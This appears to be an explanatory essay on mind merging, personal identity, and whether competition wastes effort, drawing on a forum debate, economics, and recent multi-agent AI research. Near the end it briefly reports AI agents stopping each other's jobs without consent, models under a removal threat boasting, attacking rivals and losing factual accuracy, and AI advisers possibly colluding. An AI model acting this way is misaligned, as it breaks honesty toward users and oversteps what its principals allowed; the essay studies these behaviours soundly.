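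Another commenter told Goetz that it might not matter whether anyone else could tell whether you had died. On this view, you die when you have lost enough of your components, or enough of your claim on them, and you can decide beforehand how much is enough. Such a definition could be useful in practice. For example, someone could leave instructions to restore a backup if less than 60% of their character remained. But people can choose bad definitions, and defining survival as the survival of your bank account would not make you live longer.

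### What Yudkowsky said he wanted

Earlier in the thread, a commenter had said that he would be a useless child among superior beings and would prefer a future of people on his own level. Yudkowsky replied that he had guessed many people would feel this way. This was one reason for his own aim, which involved no merger: he wanted to learn how to build a "Very Powerful Optimization Process" that was deliberately not a person.

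This process would have no subjective experience, feel no pleasure or pain, and place no value on itself. It would guard humans while they matured into adults, and as a lesser task it could revive people from cryonic storage. Yudkowsky compared building an AI that was a person to having a child, which he thought nobody should do merely because an emergency calls for a guardian. He wrote, "An emergency measure should do as little as possible, and everything necessary." He feared that a superintelligent person would supersede humans just by existing, and that a handful of programmers would then have determined what form humanity's adulthood took. He also denied wanting to keep human flesh around forever.

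Goetz's charge misdescribes this aim, because the process would protect people rather than absorb them. But a guardian that leaves the form of adulthood open would also let adults choose the world Goetz described. A guardian against death also needs a definition of death, since it would have to decide whether to stop a man who was selling off most of his memories, and Goetz was right to ask for the missing terms on that point.

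Yudkowsky admitted that he had only a vague idea of what it takes for a mind not to be a person. Other commenters doubted that the distinction would make much difference. One pointed out that surgeons, relief workers and everyone else who tries to act like an adult would be obsolete whether a process or a person replaced them. A later commenter wrote that an AI able to keep every bad decision from having consequences would end consciousness as we know it. This is close to Goetz's "equivalent transformation", but it is true only because the commenter defined "consciousness" to include being limited roughly as humans are. People under such an AI would still see, remember and make plans.

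### Vinge on divisible egos

The idea that minds could be split into tradable pieces predates this exchange. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) expected minds far beyond the human level to communicate at widely varying bandwidths, some far higher than those of speech or writing. He asked what would happen when "pieces of ego can be copied and merged", and when self-awareness could grow or shrink to suit the problem. He considered these essential features of the singularity. He did not answer the question, and thought the new era would be too different to fit the usual frame of good and evil, which is based on isolated, unchanging minds with limited communication between them.

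Vinge took some comfort from the thought that much of what we value, such as knowledge, memory and thought, need never be lost. But all of these could outlast the person who had them, so he may be describing only absorption. He also described a darker possibility, which he suggested could be scarier than extinction. A very great mind would probably be a society of lesser ones, and some of its parts might be roughly human, "self-aware daemons in the lower functioning of larger sentients". (A daemon is a program that runs in the background.) Some might be so single-minded that today they would be in a mental hospital.

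He tentatively suggested distinguishing self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them. In Goetz's world, a server farm that constantly exchanged huge amounts of data with the rest of someone's mind would then be part of that person, no matter who owned it. This seems sensible for emotions and perception but works badly for control, because stopping a mind or overruling a decision takes very little bandwidth. Vinge estimated that a link into the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, and that even 100 bits per second would greatly help some stroke victims. The slower link would be fast enough to give orders, even though the faster one might carry only a film.

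### Shared memory

We can say who dies in Goetz's world only after applying the four questions (about experience, memory and character, refusal, and reversal) to each part of that world separately.

People in this world buy, sell and rent memories, and most of what anyone remembers happened to somebody else. A buyer may legally own the seller's experience, and the seller must then either erase it or pay a fee to recall it.

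Trade of this kind does not end anyone's experience, and buying memories removes nothing from the buyer. Suppose someone with 1,000 memories of their own buys 9,000 from strangers. The buyer still has all of the original 1,000, and so easily passes Parfit's threshold, which depends on how much carries over, not on how much is added. But if every memory is equally likely to be recalled, nine in ten of those that come to mind will be from other people's lives, which would probably change the buyer's character before long.

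People who sell part of their mind lose nothing psychologically if they keep a copy. Only the legal ownership changes, as when a songwriter sells the rights to a song and must then pay to perform it. Erasing the copy does cut links to the past, and people who cannot afford the fee to use their own memories could be forced to erase them.

Ribbonfarm's *Immortality in the Ocean of Infinite Memories* (2014) describes attaching to your mind, like a prosthesis, the memories of someone who died on the day you were born, as a sort of reincarnation for that person. It would be a limited reincarnation, because the dead person's plans and temperament would not come with the memories, and there would still be only one stream of experience, yours. The dead person would at best be absorbed into your mind, and for you the result would be more like knowing their biography from the inside.

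People could refuse to trade for as long as they could afford to. A trade would also be easier to reverse than one of Parfit's fusions, because a market in memories would need records of who had sold what. But if someone had bought a stranger's memories of a divorce, returning them would not undo any decisions the buyer had already made because of them.

### Outsourced processing

A company in India computes people's emotional responses, and other suppliers run other parts of their minds. A server farm in Singapore does most of the heavy computing behind a person's consciousness. Some of these outside processes do more computing than the parts the person owns, and many people may have pooled their money to buy one very good emotional system.

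If minds can run on computers at all, it shouldn't matter how far away the computers are or whether they are rented. A patient with a rented pacemaker is still alive in the ordinary sense. The amount of outside computing is also a doubtful guide to whether the same subject continues. The cerebellum contains most of the neurons in a human brain, yet people who lose much of it remain conscious. So outsourcing mostly blurs the practical boundary of the person, and the subject can go on as before.

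The exception would be a supplier whose system has feelings of its own. The system might compute a fear that only the customer feels, much as the adrenal glands contribute to fear without being afraid. Or it might feel the fear too. If so, there is an extra subject that nobody has counted, and cancelling the contract could be bad for that subject.

Character is more at risk than experience. Millions of people with the same emotional system would come to find the same things frightening, funny or sad, and one update could change all their temperaments overnight. This might affect only a small share of each person's psychological links, but Parfit wanted distinctive links to count for more, and a person's sense of humor is among the most distinctive things about them.

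A customer renting an emotional system could switch to another supplier, if there were one, or return to their original system, if it were still in storage. Otherwise, leaving would mean having no emotions.

### Outside control of thoughts

In Goetz's more threatening description of employment, an employer owns the worker's thoughts during working hours, is allowed to write to the worker's brain, and controls which processes run. An automatic agent rents out parts of the worker from second to second, and the worker has sold shares in themselves that give the holders a say in what the worker does. There may also be a higher conscious process that regards the worker as part of itself and can, under the standard employment agreement, alter the worker's mind without asking.

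A worker who rents out their mind for a shift may survive as a subject of experience. If the employer only pauses the worker's own thinking, the gap resembles dreamless sleep. If the employer runs its own thoughts through the worker's stream of experience, someone still experiences them, though the worker no longer produces them. Whether the worker's memory and character survive depends on what the employer writes to the worker's mind and whether it restores the earlier state afterwards.

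A worker who gives an employer write permission to their mind first loses the power to refuse. An ordinary employer also has a say over what someone does all day, but a worker who comes to hate the job can resign, because the employer cannot delete the wish to leave. An employer with write permission can, which makes a contractual right to leave worthless. The worker's cheerful consent at the end of the year would be no evidence that the arrangement was good for them.

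This also defeats the suggestion that people should decide beforehand what counts as their own death, because anyone who can edit a person can edit that person's definition. The definition would only be useful if someone else kept it, along with a backup that the employer can't touch. These two precautions would also make the arrangement reversible, which it probably isn't without them.

### Circular dependence

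In the last part of Goetz's scenario, the emotion company's customers may unknowingly do some of its computing, and so help produce their own emotions. These loops branch and rejoin until one person's work contributes to the feelings of trillions. Some parts of a person's mind also consider themselves conscious, and may secretly rent out parts of their own.

People can depend on each other and remain distinct, as a farmer and a baker do when one supplies wheat and the other bread. In Goetz's version of this dependence, however, a single computation might be part of several people's feelings at once, which would make it hard to count the subjects. Each person may still have a stream of experience, but the streams would share parts, and some of those parts may be subjects themselves.

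Goetz saw this difficulty. He argued in his answer to Tyler that talk of a single top-level mind leads people to overlook other places where consciousness might exist, and he suggested two ways to look for them. The first is to require that a conscious entity's thoughts can be matched to the outside world in exactly one way. An adding machine fails this test because its numbers could stand for apples or votes. The test might exclude very simple parts, but it only sets a lower bound, and an emotional system complex enough to serve millions of people could well pass.

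Goetz's second suggestion is to treat consciousness as proportional to a process's freedom, measured by an entropy that relates its inputs to its possible outputs. He gave no formula, but the natural candidate is the conditional entropy $H(\text{output}\mid\text{input})$, the uncertainty about what a process will do once we know its inputs. A fair coin then scores one bit per toss. An emulation that runs as a deterministic program scores zero if its inputs include its own stored state, even if it is a perfect copy of a human being. This version of the measure gets both cases wrong, though Goetz offered his suggestions only as a start.

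A circle does no more harm to memory and character than a simple outsourcing contract, but it makes refusal and reversal much harder, even if no single contract is oppressive. Someone who stops work may cut off part of their own emotional supply and disturb many strangers, and returning everyone to independence would mean untangling all the circles at once.

### When death is like cutting toenails

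People don't mourn a toenail clipping, because it feels nothing, contains nothing unique, and will grow back, and because its owner chooses when to cut it. Tyler's comparison works for parts of a mind that are similar in these respects. Someone who deletes a duplicate memory, or ends the lease on an unfeeling emotion program that has a good replacement, has not killed anyone.

Cold Takes' *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)* features a fictional digital person, Alice, who explains why she does not consider herself dead although her biological brain is gone. Death scares her because it would leave nobody like her in the world, break off her life story with her hopes unresolved, and prevent people who care about her from being with her, but none of this has happened.

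By Alice's test, Tyler may also be right about a copy made this morning and merged back tonight, because everything it learned would continue. He would be wrong about the only copy of someone, even if the organism kept that person's skills and never noticed the difference. But Alice's list leaves out experience. An unconscious replica that looked after her friends and finished her projects would meet all three conditions while Alice felt nothing. If a part has feelings of its own, it also matters whether the part minds. Deleting a whole copy that might object is a harder case, and some people have imagined teams of copies that accept being deleted.

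The comparison takes the organism's point of view, from which any one member might well be a nail clipping. Tyler was similarly unconcerned about the deaths of cells. But Goetz asked about "you", and in his world you might be the toe or the nail rather than the whole organism.

### Losing 5% a year

These changes could happen suddenly, or so gradually that there would be nothing to notice. Vinge thought anyone who lived long enough would change beyond recognition anyway. After a few thousand years, a mind that stayed at the same capacity would look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person". To live indefinitely, a mind would have to grow, and once it had grown enough, it might feel little in common with the person it had been.

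In Vinge's description nothing is lost on the way, since the later being is everything the original was and vastly more. That is the same dilution as buying 9,000 memories, except that this time the additions are one's own. Real people also forget things and change their minds. So suppose that someone starts with 1,000 direct psychological links to their present self and loses 5% of those that remain each year. The number left after $t$ years is

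$$N(t)=1000\times0.95^{\,t}.$$

| Years | Links left |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 950 |
| 5 | 774 |
| 10 | 599 |
| 13 | 513 |
| 14 | 488 |
| 30 | 215 |
| 45 | 99 |

The total falls below half in the fourteenth year, but no single year looks like a death. The person loses 50 links in the first year, about one a week, while Parfit's threshold would allow a loss of 500 in one night. New links form all the time, so each day's person has about as many links to the day before as ever.

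On one reading, the person has survived, because Parfit's chain of psychological continuity never breaks, even after 135 years, when on average less than one of the original links would be left. On this reading the person is transformed, however drastically, and the fourteenth year has no special importance.

The other reading is that the earlier person has been slowly disappearing, and that by the fourteenth year most of what mattered in their survival is gone. There is no date of death because there was no single event. Cold Takes' *What counts as death* defends a view like this, called "constant replacement". The writer feels that his self of ten years ago is a different person whose memories he happens to have. He reasons that his self a minute from now should also be a different person, though to a much smaller degree, and he finds this calming.

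The first reading seems right for deciding who owns the house, and the second for deciding what to look forward to. Someone who planned to enjoy the far future in person should not take much comfort from an unbroken chain. But most people change a great deal in fourteen years without anyone feeling bereaved, so falling below half cannot in itself be as bad as dying.

The 5% is made up to keep the arithmetic simple, and real losses would probably slow down, because a first language and a deep-seated temperament last longer than the memory of a meal. A commenter on *Beyond the Reach of God*, defending people who might not want to wake from cryonic storage, guessed at much higher rates: we lose about 1% of ourselves every night, 5% when someone we love dies, and at least 20% if we wake a thousand years from now in a completely changed society. If the nightly 1% were permanent, half of a person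 would be gone in 69 nights and over 97% within a year, which is plainly too fast. The commenter said that what we lose grows back, but new growth links us to the old self only if it restores what was there before.

An ordinary long life also differs from a slow merger in what replaces the lost material. A woman who changes over fourteen years does so mostly through her own experiences and choices. Suppose instead that each year she and everyone else replace the missing 5% with memories and responses from a common stock. After 45 years, about nine-tenths of each person comes from the stock. They still have separate streams of experience, but a final fusion would have little left to destroy, and they have passed Parfit's test every night.

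A safeguard that compared people only with who they were the day before would fail to stop a gradual merger. It would have to compare them with a record made before they began merging. It would also need to identify the source of the changes, or it would raise an alarm when people changed simply by growing up.

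## The dispute over whether competition wastes effort

In the comments on *Beyond the Reach of God*, Tyler and Goetz disagreed about whether competition wastes effort. Tyler saw efficiency as one benefit of merging minds, because a merged world would avoid the duplicated work and the damage that come with rivalry. Goetz thought that competition finds better solutions than a central mind could. Their argument was mostly about how to organise work, which has less to do with fusing minds than it first seems.

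### The exchange between Tyler and Goetz

Goetz first objected to picturing the world as a machine whose parts all work under one control and towards one end. He wrote that large living systems, such as ecosystems and economies, work best with many competing agents, some randomness and no central control. One reason was that no agent can hold all the available information, so even perfect reasoners would keep disagreeing. Another was that a search through a large space of possible solutions works better from many random starting points than from one.

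He also had a moral reason for keeping competition. People love their partners and children and enjoy achieving things because evolution favoured ancestors who did. Goetz feared that without competition nothing would preserve these feelings, and a central mind intent on saving energy might eliminate them.

Tyler replied that the idea was that one big organism might happen, for example because one power came to outweigh the rest, not that it would be optimal. Communism had not yet competed successfully with capitalism, but if all living systems fused, they would have no competitors, so it would hardly matter how well they worked together. Even so, he thought competition looked very bad in theory: "Fighting with each other can't possibly be efficient." He argued that rivals should settle most battles in simulation, which would identify the winner early and without damage. Deer and sea lions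 already do something similar when they snort or bellow to show who would win. People do it through international sport and through business, where a company that dies is only a "virtual creature" and most of its staff leave unharmed.

Goetz answered that a simulation is a computation too. If competition is the best way to search, most places where consciousness could exist will be inside the simulated contests. Either the contestants are conscious and some of them lose, or they are not conscious and the universe is active but mostly "dead".

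Tyler disputed the premise. He argued that a good optimiser can run trials, inspect the results, make changes and repeat without needing several intelligent agents or harming any sentient ones. He thought competition between firms looks good only because people manage large structures so badly that even a stupid evolutionary algorithm does better, despite duplicating effort. He expected management to improve.

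Goetz thought that some problems would be so complicated that each trial would take an organisation as complex as a corporation or a nation. Its members would need emotions to judge quickly when a situation is too complicated to work through. Emotions also make agents look after themselves, so nobody has to direct each one, and stop them from being too rational. Suppose that 1,000 agents start searching from random points and one is doing very well. The other 999 would rationally copy it, and the variety would be lost. It is better if each agent is attached to its own starting point. Goetz saw signs of too much copying in the monotony of big companies' films and video games.

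He called Tyler's position the argument for communism and asked what would change to make it work. Tyler pointed to animal bodies and insect colonies as proof that large-scale cooperation can succeed. As for the contestants, programmers whose code fails a test undo a few changes and carry on, and rarely need to discard the whole program.

Tyler's examples are weaker than he thought, because bodies and colonies became good at cooperating while competing with other bodies and colonies. There is also a tension in his position, since efficiency is a poor reason to get rid of rivals if waste does not matter without them.

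### Variation, selection and rivalry

Both men used "competition" for three things that can occur separately. *Variation* means people or machines make different attempts. *Selection* means someone or something keeps the better ones and drops the rest. *Rivalry for survival* means those who make losing attempts lose their livelihood or life.

Bacteria competing for sugar show variation, selection and rivalry. A cook who tries five recipes and keeps the best one has variation and selection without rivalry. Two identical armies fighting over a valley have rivalry with almost no variation.

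Tyler accepts variation and selection as parts of a good optimiser and rejects only rivalry. Goetz's arguments about random starts and copying support variation but give little support to rivalry. Tyler and Goetz therefore disagreed less than they seemed to. They could still disagree about whether one controller would allow enough variation and select well, and about whether rivalry achieves anything that variation and selection cannot.

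The evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson takes a middle position in Evonomics' *David Sloan Wilson interview with Tim O'Reilly* (2020). He thinks self-interest does not reliably serve the common good, but also that the world is too complex for a group of experts to carry out a grand plan. He wants societies to manage evolution deliberately by choosing a target, encouraging variation around it, and copying the practices that work. This process discards the practices that fail, and the people who tried them can try something else.

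### Fights that both sides would pay to avoid

Suppose that North and South fight over something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning all of it, and fighting costs each of them 20. Each side expects

$$0.5\times100-20=30.$$

Together they expect 60, so the fight destroys 40. Any split that gives each side more than 30 is better for both.

Tyler is clearly right about this case, and the simulation that replaces the fight could be crude. Suppose it wrongly gives North a 60% chance of winning and the two sides divide the prize 60–40. South still gets 10 more than it would expect from fighting. The estimate can be wrong by almost 20 percentage points in either direction before one side would rather fight.

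So why do fights happen? The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave two main answers.

The first is private information that each side has a reason to misrepresent. Suppose North has a secret weapon that raises its real chance of winning to 95%. North now expects 75 from fighting and will accept no less. South, which believes the odds are even, will not let North have more than 70. North could reveal the weapon, but South might then find a defence against it. Claiming to have a secret weapon would not convince South, since a weak North would make the same claim.

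The second is that one side cannot trust the other to keep a promise. Suppose the odds are even today, but both sides know that North would win a war next year 95% of the time. North would then demand at least 75, leaving South with at most 25, so South does better to fight now for an expected 30. An even split would give South 50, but North has no way to commit to not reopening the deal next year.

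A simulation by itself cannot stop either side from feeding it false information or make the loser hand over the prize. A sea lion's bellow works as a signal of size because a small sea lion cannot easily fake a big one's bellow. States have few signals that are as hard to fake.

Minds that run on computers might have better ones. The AI researcher Beren Millidge suggests in a 2025 talk, published as *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, that AIs could read each other's source code and thoughts, which might make deception almost impossible. They might also merge instead of trading. A complete merger would solve both of Fearon's problems, because North and South would no longer be separate parties who could keep secrets from each other or break promises. But they could solve both problems without merging, since inspection would reveal the secrets and an outside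 enforcer could hold both sides to their promises. A court can settle a dispute between neighbours without either reading the other's mind, but it needs more power than either of them, so this solution does require common control of force.

### Ten searches and one early leader

Suppose that ten laboratories look for a cure, each with a different approach that has a 10% chance of working. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

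$$1-0.9^{10}\approx65\%.$$

After a month, one laboratory has an encouraging result, and the other nine switch to its approach. All ten now succeed or fail together, so the chance of a cure falls towards 10%, though the nine extra teams may improve the shared approach a little. If five approaches were left, the chance would be 41%.

A single planner could run all ten searches and forbid anyone to switch early, so the gain from 10% to 65% comes from variation and doesn't require rivalry. Ten rivals might also produce that variation, but they might not if they are free to copy each other.

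*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) gives an example from medicine. Early studies seemed to support the idea that stomach acid causes ulcers, and an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria. Research on bacteria nearly disappeared, though we now know that a bacterium causes many ulcers. Doctors had separate careers and laboratories, and nobody had ordered them to stop looking, but they mostly followed the same early lead.

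The philosopher Kevin Zollman tested something close to Goetz's idea about emotional attachment in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). In his computer models, scientists choose between two methods and learn from their own results and their colleagues'. A community can settle on the worse method if unlucky early results spread quickly. It does better if its members communicate less or hold stubbornly to their first opinions. But if they communicate little and are also very stubborn, they may take far too long to agree on the better method. Attachment to a starting point is therefore useful in moderation, and a planner could get the same benefit by delaying the news.

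Economists who study patent races have found the kind of waste that bothered Tyler. In such a race, the first firm to make an invention takes the whole reward. Glenn Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, showed that free entry can attract too many firms, because each new firm counts a prize it takes from another firm as a gain, though society gains nothing from the transfer.

In the example of the ten laboratories, suppose a cure is worth 100 to society, the winner receives all of that, and each search costs 5. A planner would run seven searches, because the seventh adds about 5.3 to the expected value and an eighth would add only about 4.8, which is less than it costs. Rival firms would keep entering as long as each one's equal chance at the prize is worth at least 5, which is true for up to 16 firms.

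| | Seven planned searches | Sixteen rival searches |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance of a cure | 52% | 81% |
| Expected value | 52 | 81 |
| Total cost | 35 | 80 |
| Expected gain | 17 | 1 |

Competing firms find the cure more often but waste nearly all the benefit. This assumes the winner receives the cure's full value. If the winner could keep only half, just one firm would enter, and it would only break even. Inventors often capture far less than the full value of their inventions, so firms in a real market may just as easily do too little research as too much.

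Rivals may also choose approaches that are too similar, as Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin argued in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987). Suppose two firms use the same approach, which has a 10% chance of winning a prize of 100, and split the prize if it works. Each expects 5. If one firm switches to an independent approach that is just as good, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 19%, and each expects 9.5. Society gains 9, but the firm that switched gains only 4.5. If switching costs 6, the firm won't switch, although a planner would pay for the change.

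### Knowledge that nobody can collect

These examples assume that the planner knows the costs and the chances of success. Goetz doubted that any single agent could know so much, and economists had argued about this long before. Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, pointed out that an economy depends on countless facts about particular times and places, such as which ship has room for more cargo or which machine is idle. The people who know these facts cannot pass them all on to a planner, and many would arrive too late. Prices let people use this knowledge anyway. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, though very few need to know why.

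The economist Oskar Lange had already proposed a socialist alternative in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936). A planning board would set prices, and the managers of state firms would take those prices as given and minimize their costs. The board would raise the price of anything in short supply and lower the price of anything in surplus, so it could correct its mistakes without understanding every cause. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange argued that computers could do this work faster and that the market was itself a kind of outdated calculating device. Tyler has much the same confidence in future management.

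Faster computers help, but the economy also grows more complicated, and the work of planning it grows faster than the economy does. Cosma Shalizi, in a review of Francis Spufford's *Red Plenty*, used an estimate in which the work rises with roughly the 3.5th power of the number of variables. Doubling the number of products then multiplies the work by about 11. In a world of digital minds, many of the things to plan for would be as complex as the planner.

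*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay that draws on Shalizi's review, relates this debate to the economist Ronald Coase's question of why firms, where managers plan what happens, exist if markets work so well. Coase answered that buying everything on the market has its own costs, such as negotiation and the risk of betrayal. Planning and markets therefore coexist, and the boundary between them moves when those costs change.

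The essay then defends rivalry itself. A firm can plan quickly and cleverly but may aim at the wrong thing. Bankruptcy is a slower and cruder test, but it depends on whether customers actually pay, and the planners cannot explain away the result. Someone has to select among planners as well as plans, and a planner is badly placed to do this to itself. Rivalry for survival therefore has a real advantage that one big organism would lack. But this advantage requires only that organisations can fail, and as Tyler said, when a company fails the people mostly walk away.

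Millidge uses similar reasoning to explain why no ancient empire conquered the world. A pharaoh had to send generals who might want to become pharaoh and officials who might keep the taxes. An AI could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it, so the problems that have limited the size of empires might largely disappear. This favours bigger units, though exact copies would share the original's blind spots.

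The speed of light would still limit how closely the parts of a large mind could coordinate. Millidge considers a Dyson sphere, a structure built around a star to capture its energy. It would be several light-minutes across, so a thought involving the whole sphere might take minutes, during which its parts could have a great many thoughts of their own. The parts would have to act on local information that the rest did not yet have, so even a single mind would face Hayek's problem.

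### Groups of AI agents that share resources

Researchers can now test parts of this dispute on AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared two ways of serving several people who all need the same scarce resource. In one, a single agent, the coordinator, served everyone. In the other, each person had their own agent, and the agents could message each other.

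The study used 77 scenarios in four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers sharing a queue for adding code to a project before a deadline, patients needing urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, and groups sharing an order or a booking. It used up to five models and usually ran each arrangement 20 times in each scenario.

The coordinator did better than the team of separate agents in all four settings. With the shared budget, a Claude Opus 5 coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, while a team achieved 30%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%. When the agents could not exchange messages, the Opus 5 team achieved 7% and the Sonnet 5 team 2%.

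Fighting among agents explains little of this. In the larger teams, most agents never did anything. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents that used GPT or Qwen models stopped or shrank each other's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, but runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario.

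Information was also a smaller obstacle than Hayek might have expected. In some clinic scenarios, the facts that made a patient's case urgent arrived over several calls. In 80% of the cases where teams of Opus 5 agents failed such a patient, at least one agent had all the facts by the end, but none had made the appointment. In the group orders and bookings, agents nearly always sent the key request to the agent that completed the purchase, but that agent had the message in front of it at the time of payment in only 47–67% of runs.

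Paliskara and colleagues then gave the separate agents simple rules. For the code queue, they added a team leader and told every agent the order of priority. For the clinic, they told the agents not to pass urgent patients on to other services, to act on information from any caller, and to book before ending the call. The table shows the share of the best possible value achieved in the queue and the share of successful bookings in the clinic.

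| Setting and model | Coordinator | Separate agents | Separate agents with rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Code queue, Opus 5 | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Code queue, Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% | 97% |
| Clinic, Opus 5 | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% |
| Clinic, Sonnet 5 | 74.2% | 65.3% | 91.8% |

The last column shows that separate agents can share a scarce resource well if they have a common procedure. It does not prove that teams are better, because the coordinators apparently did not receive the same rules. With the shared budget, teams of four and eight also outperformed the coordinator when they had a leader told to aim for the most valuable work, but teams of sixteen did not.

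Separate agents can also get in each other's way because they are too alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between services with limited capacity. In one condition, every agent in a group received the same number in its instructions, and in another, each received a different number. Both conditions used the same full set of numbers and instructions, grouped differently. With two of the models, agents chose each service about as often in one condition as in the other, but the groups with different numbers completed markedly more requests, so variation helped even without rivalry between agents.

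### Groups of AI agents that search

Sharing agents' discoveries helps a search, but it can also make every agent follow the leader. *SwarmResearch* (Virk, Edds and colleagues, 2026) describes agents with a shared memory that abandon their own directions when they see another agent do better. Goetz had already worried about this with his 999 searches.

Their remedy was a central planner that limits what the search agents know. The planner, an agent called the Shepherd, sees summaries of every attempt and decides where each new search should start. The search agents see only the line of work they are continuing and whatever the Shepherd tells them. On 13 of 15 problems in mathematics, computer systems and programming contests, this method beat or roughly matched two others, including CORAL, a system in which four agents share a memory. In a separate test of making a language model produce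 text faster, the Shepherd's team reached 4.58 times the ordinary speed and CORAL reached 2.26 times, both with some loss of accuracy. Each method had only one run on each of the 15 problems, so luck may explain some of the differences.

The Shepherd is the sort of manager Tyler hoped for. Its searchers do not need an emotional attachment to their starting points to keep pursuing their own ideas, because they do not know who is winning. The Shepherd did know, and by default it began with several approaches but, like the crowd, ended up putting every searcher on the leading one. Virk and colleagues had to instruct it to keep other approaches open. They also had to stop it from prescribing specific ideas, because it could get stuck on one family of them.

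Complete isolation has drawbacks too. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes agents that try to improve a small language model. Six agents that did not see each other's work reduced its error score from 0.998 to 0.9833, while a full team that shared its results reached 0.9777, though the team also ran more experiments (71, against 50). In *CORAL* (2026), agents trying to speed up code built on another agent's work in 36% of attempts, and those attempts produced 66% of new records. More than half of each agent's strategy vocabulary was still its own.

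Giving agents different jobs may combine the benefits. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compares four independent agents, agents that shared what they learned, and agents that shared it but had specialist roles. The agents that only shared produced faster code than the independent agents in five of seven comparisons. Those that also had specialist roles produced the fastest code in all seven, beating the independent agents by 1.9–27.5%.

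Having several agents does not guarantee variation. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents could choose from 447 datasets when training a model, but all four soon built mainly on the same one. One agent noticed this and tried other data, but its versions scored lower and it dropped them. By the fourth day, all four were refining a single model.

Other results favour a simpler search. *AgentDiscover* (2026) reports that an agent in charge of the whole search got better scores at lower cost than systems with a fixed search procedure, largely because it could see the whole history of the search. In *FML-bench* (2026), which covers 18 research tasks, a simple method that kept whatever had worked best so far almost matched the most elaborate strategy. *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026) found that agents able to learn from their peers did no better than independent learners that processed the same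 amount of text. Variation is therefore most valuable when the approach that does best early on is likely to be wrong, and it can waste effort when the first good idea is close to the best one.

Few of these experiments involve rivalry for survival. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) told four then-leading models debating each other that there would be only one winner and that the loser would be "removed from the platform". With this threat added, accuracy on difficult search questions fell from 0.24 to 0.20. When the models wrote persuasive essays, their factual accuracy score fell from 0.50 to 0.26, and they boasted more and attacked each other more. Comments from a fair judge reduced this behaviour, but accuracy on the search questions then fell further, to 0.10. The threat existed only in the instructions, so the study measures how models act when they believe,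 or pretend, that they are fighting to survive.

Rivalry has one benefit that a single planner could not easily supply. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) analyses a user who takes advice from several AI systems, none of which has exactly the same aims as the user. If some mixture of the systems' aims comes close to the user's, competition for the user's choice can produce results almost as good as those from a system that shared the user's aims. The user would lose this benefit if the systems colluded, as firms do when they fix prices. Tyler mentioned price-fixing as a kind of cooperation that is hard to prevent, but it mostly saves effort for the sellers at the buyers' expense.

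### What happens to the losers of a simulated contest

Many conflicts can be simulated without facing Goetz's dilemma, in which a simulated contest either contains conscious contestants who can suffer or leaves the world with fewer minds. The simulated fight between North and South only had to estimate the odds to within 20 percentage points. An estimate that rough might need figures about money, weapons and supplies, but it would not need thousands of simulated soldiers who feel afraid.

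The dilemma is more serious when the outcome depends on what people think and feel. Someone who wanted to know whether a new kind of city would make its inhabitants happy might have to simulate them in enough detail to make them conscious. Pressing undo, as Tyler advises, would then not be harmless. If a simulated person lives through a miserable year and the programmer restores the earlier version, the misery has still happened, and the restored person has lost a year of memories. That loss is much less serious than death but more serious than a failed software test.

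Even conscious contestants need not be badly off. Goetz thought that agents who did not feel bad about failing would have to lack emotions, and probably consciousness. But a chess player can care about winning, feel disappointed after a loss and still enjoy the evening. Natural selection looked so cruel to Dawkins because animals starve and get eaten, and a contest could involve some disappointment without either.

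It is also unclear why contests between unconscious programs would leave a dead universe. They could do the searching while conscious beings did other things, just as people today leave arithmetic to calculators. The universe would be empty only if whoever controlled it saw no reason to support minds that did no useful work. Goetz feared this because he expected a central mind to value efficient use of energy above all. But that is an objection to making efficiency the highest goal. Competition could have the same result, as Nick Bostrom has argued that it might eliminate the minds we value.

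Millidge is more hopeful about competition. He thinks that kindness, friendship and anger at cheats evolved because they help creatures of roughly equal power to cooperate, and that many competing AIs might develop something similar. A single dominant mind would not need these traits, so he partly shares Goetz's worry. One commenter on the talk replied that such behaviour might not extend to humans or involve any conscious experience. The commenter wrote that companies also have reputations and make agreements, but that a world containing only companies would be dead. Even if competition gave people their capacity for love, they do not need to keep competing to love someone, since parents love an adopted child without any advantage to their genes.

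### Common control without fused minds

Efficiency is a good reason to put some resources under common control. A court that can enforce agreements prevents fights that would leave both sides worse off. A shared budget or clinic runs better when someone sets priorities. A research fund can pay for seven promising approaches when a race would attract sixteen firms or only one. In each case, the controller needs authority only over the shared resource.

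The case for one controller over everything is much weaker. Such a controller would have to know far more, and nobody outside could replace it if it pursued the wrong goal. Hayek's problem and the need for a check like bankruptcy are both reasons to leave many decisions to separate organisations, at least until a central planner has shown that it can do better.

The best efficiency argument for fusing minds is that it would remove barriers to sharing knowledge that rules can only lower. A nurse might know that a patient is about to get worse without being able to explain how they know, so no report to a planner would contain that knowledge. If the nurse's mind merged with the doctor's, nobody would have to put it into words. But the nurse could also be given permission to act. And if minds can merge at all, they could probably share particular skills or perceptions without becoming one person.

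Merging could also destroy the variation that makes a group good at searching. If ten researchers with different hunches became one mind with one favourite hunch, their chance of finding the cure would fall from 65% to 10%. The merged mind could avoid this by dividing itself into ten parts and hiding each part's results from the others for a while, but it would then give up much of the shared knowledge that was supposed to make the merger efficient.

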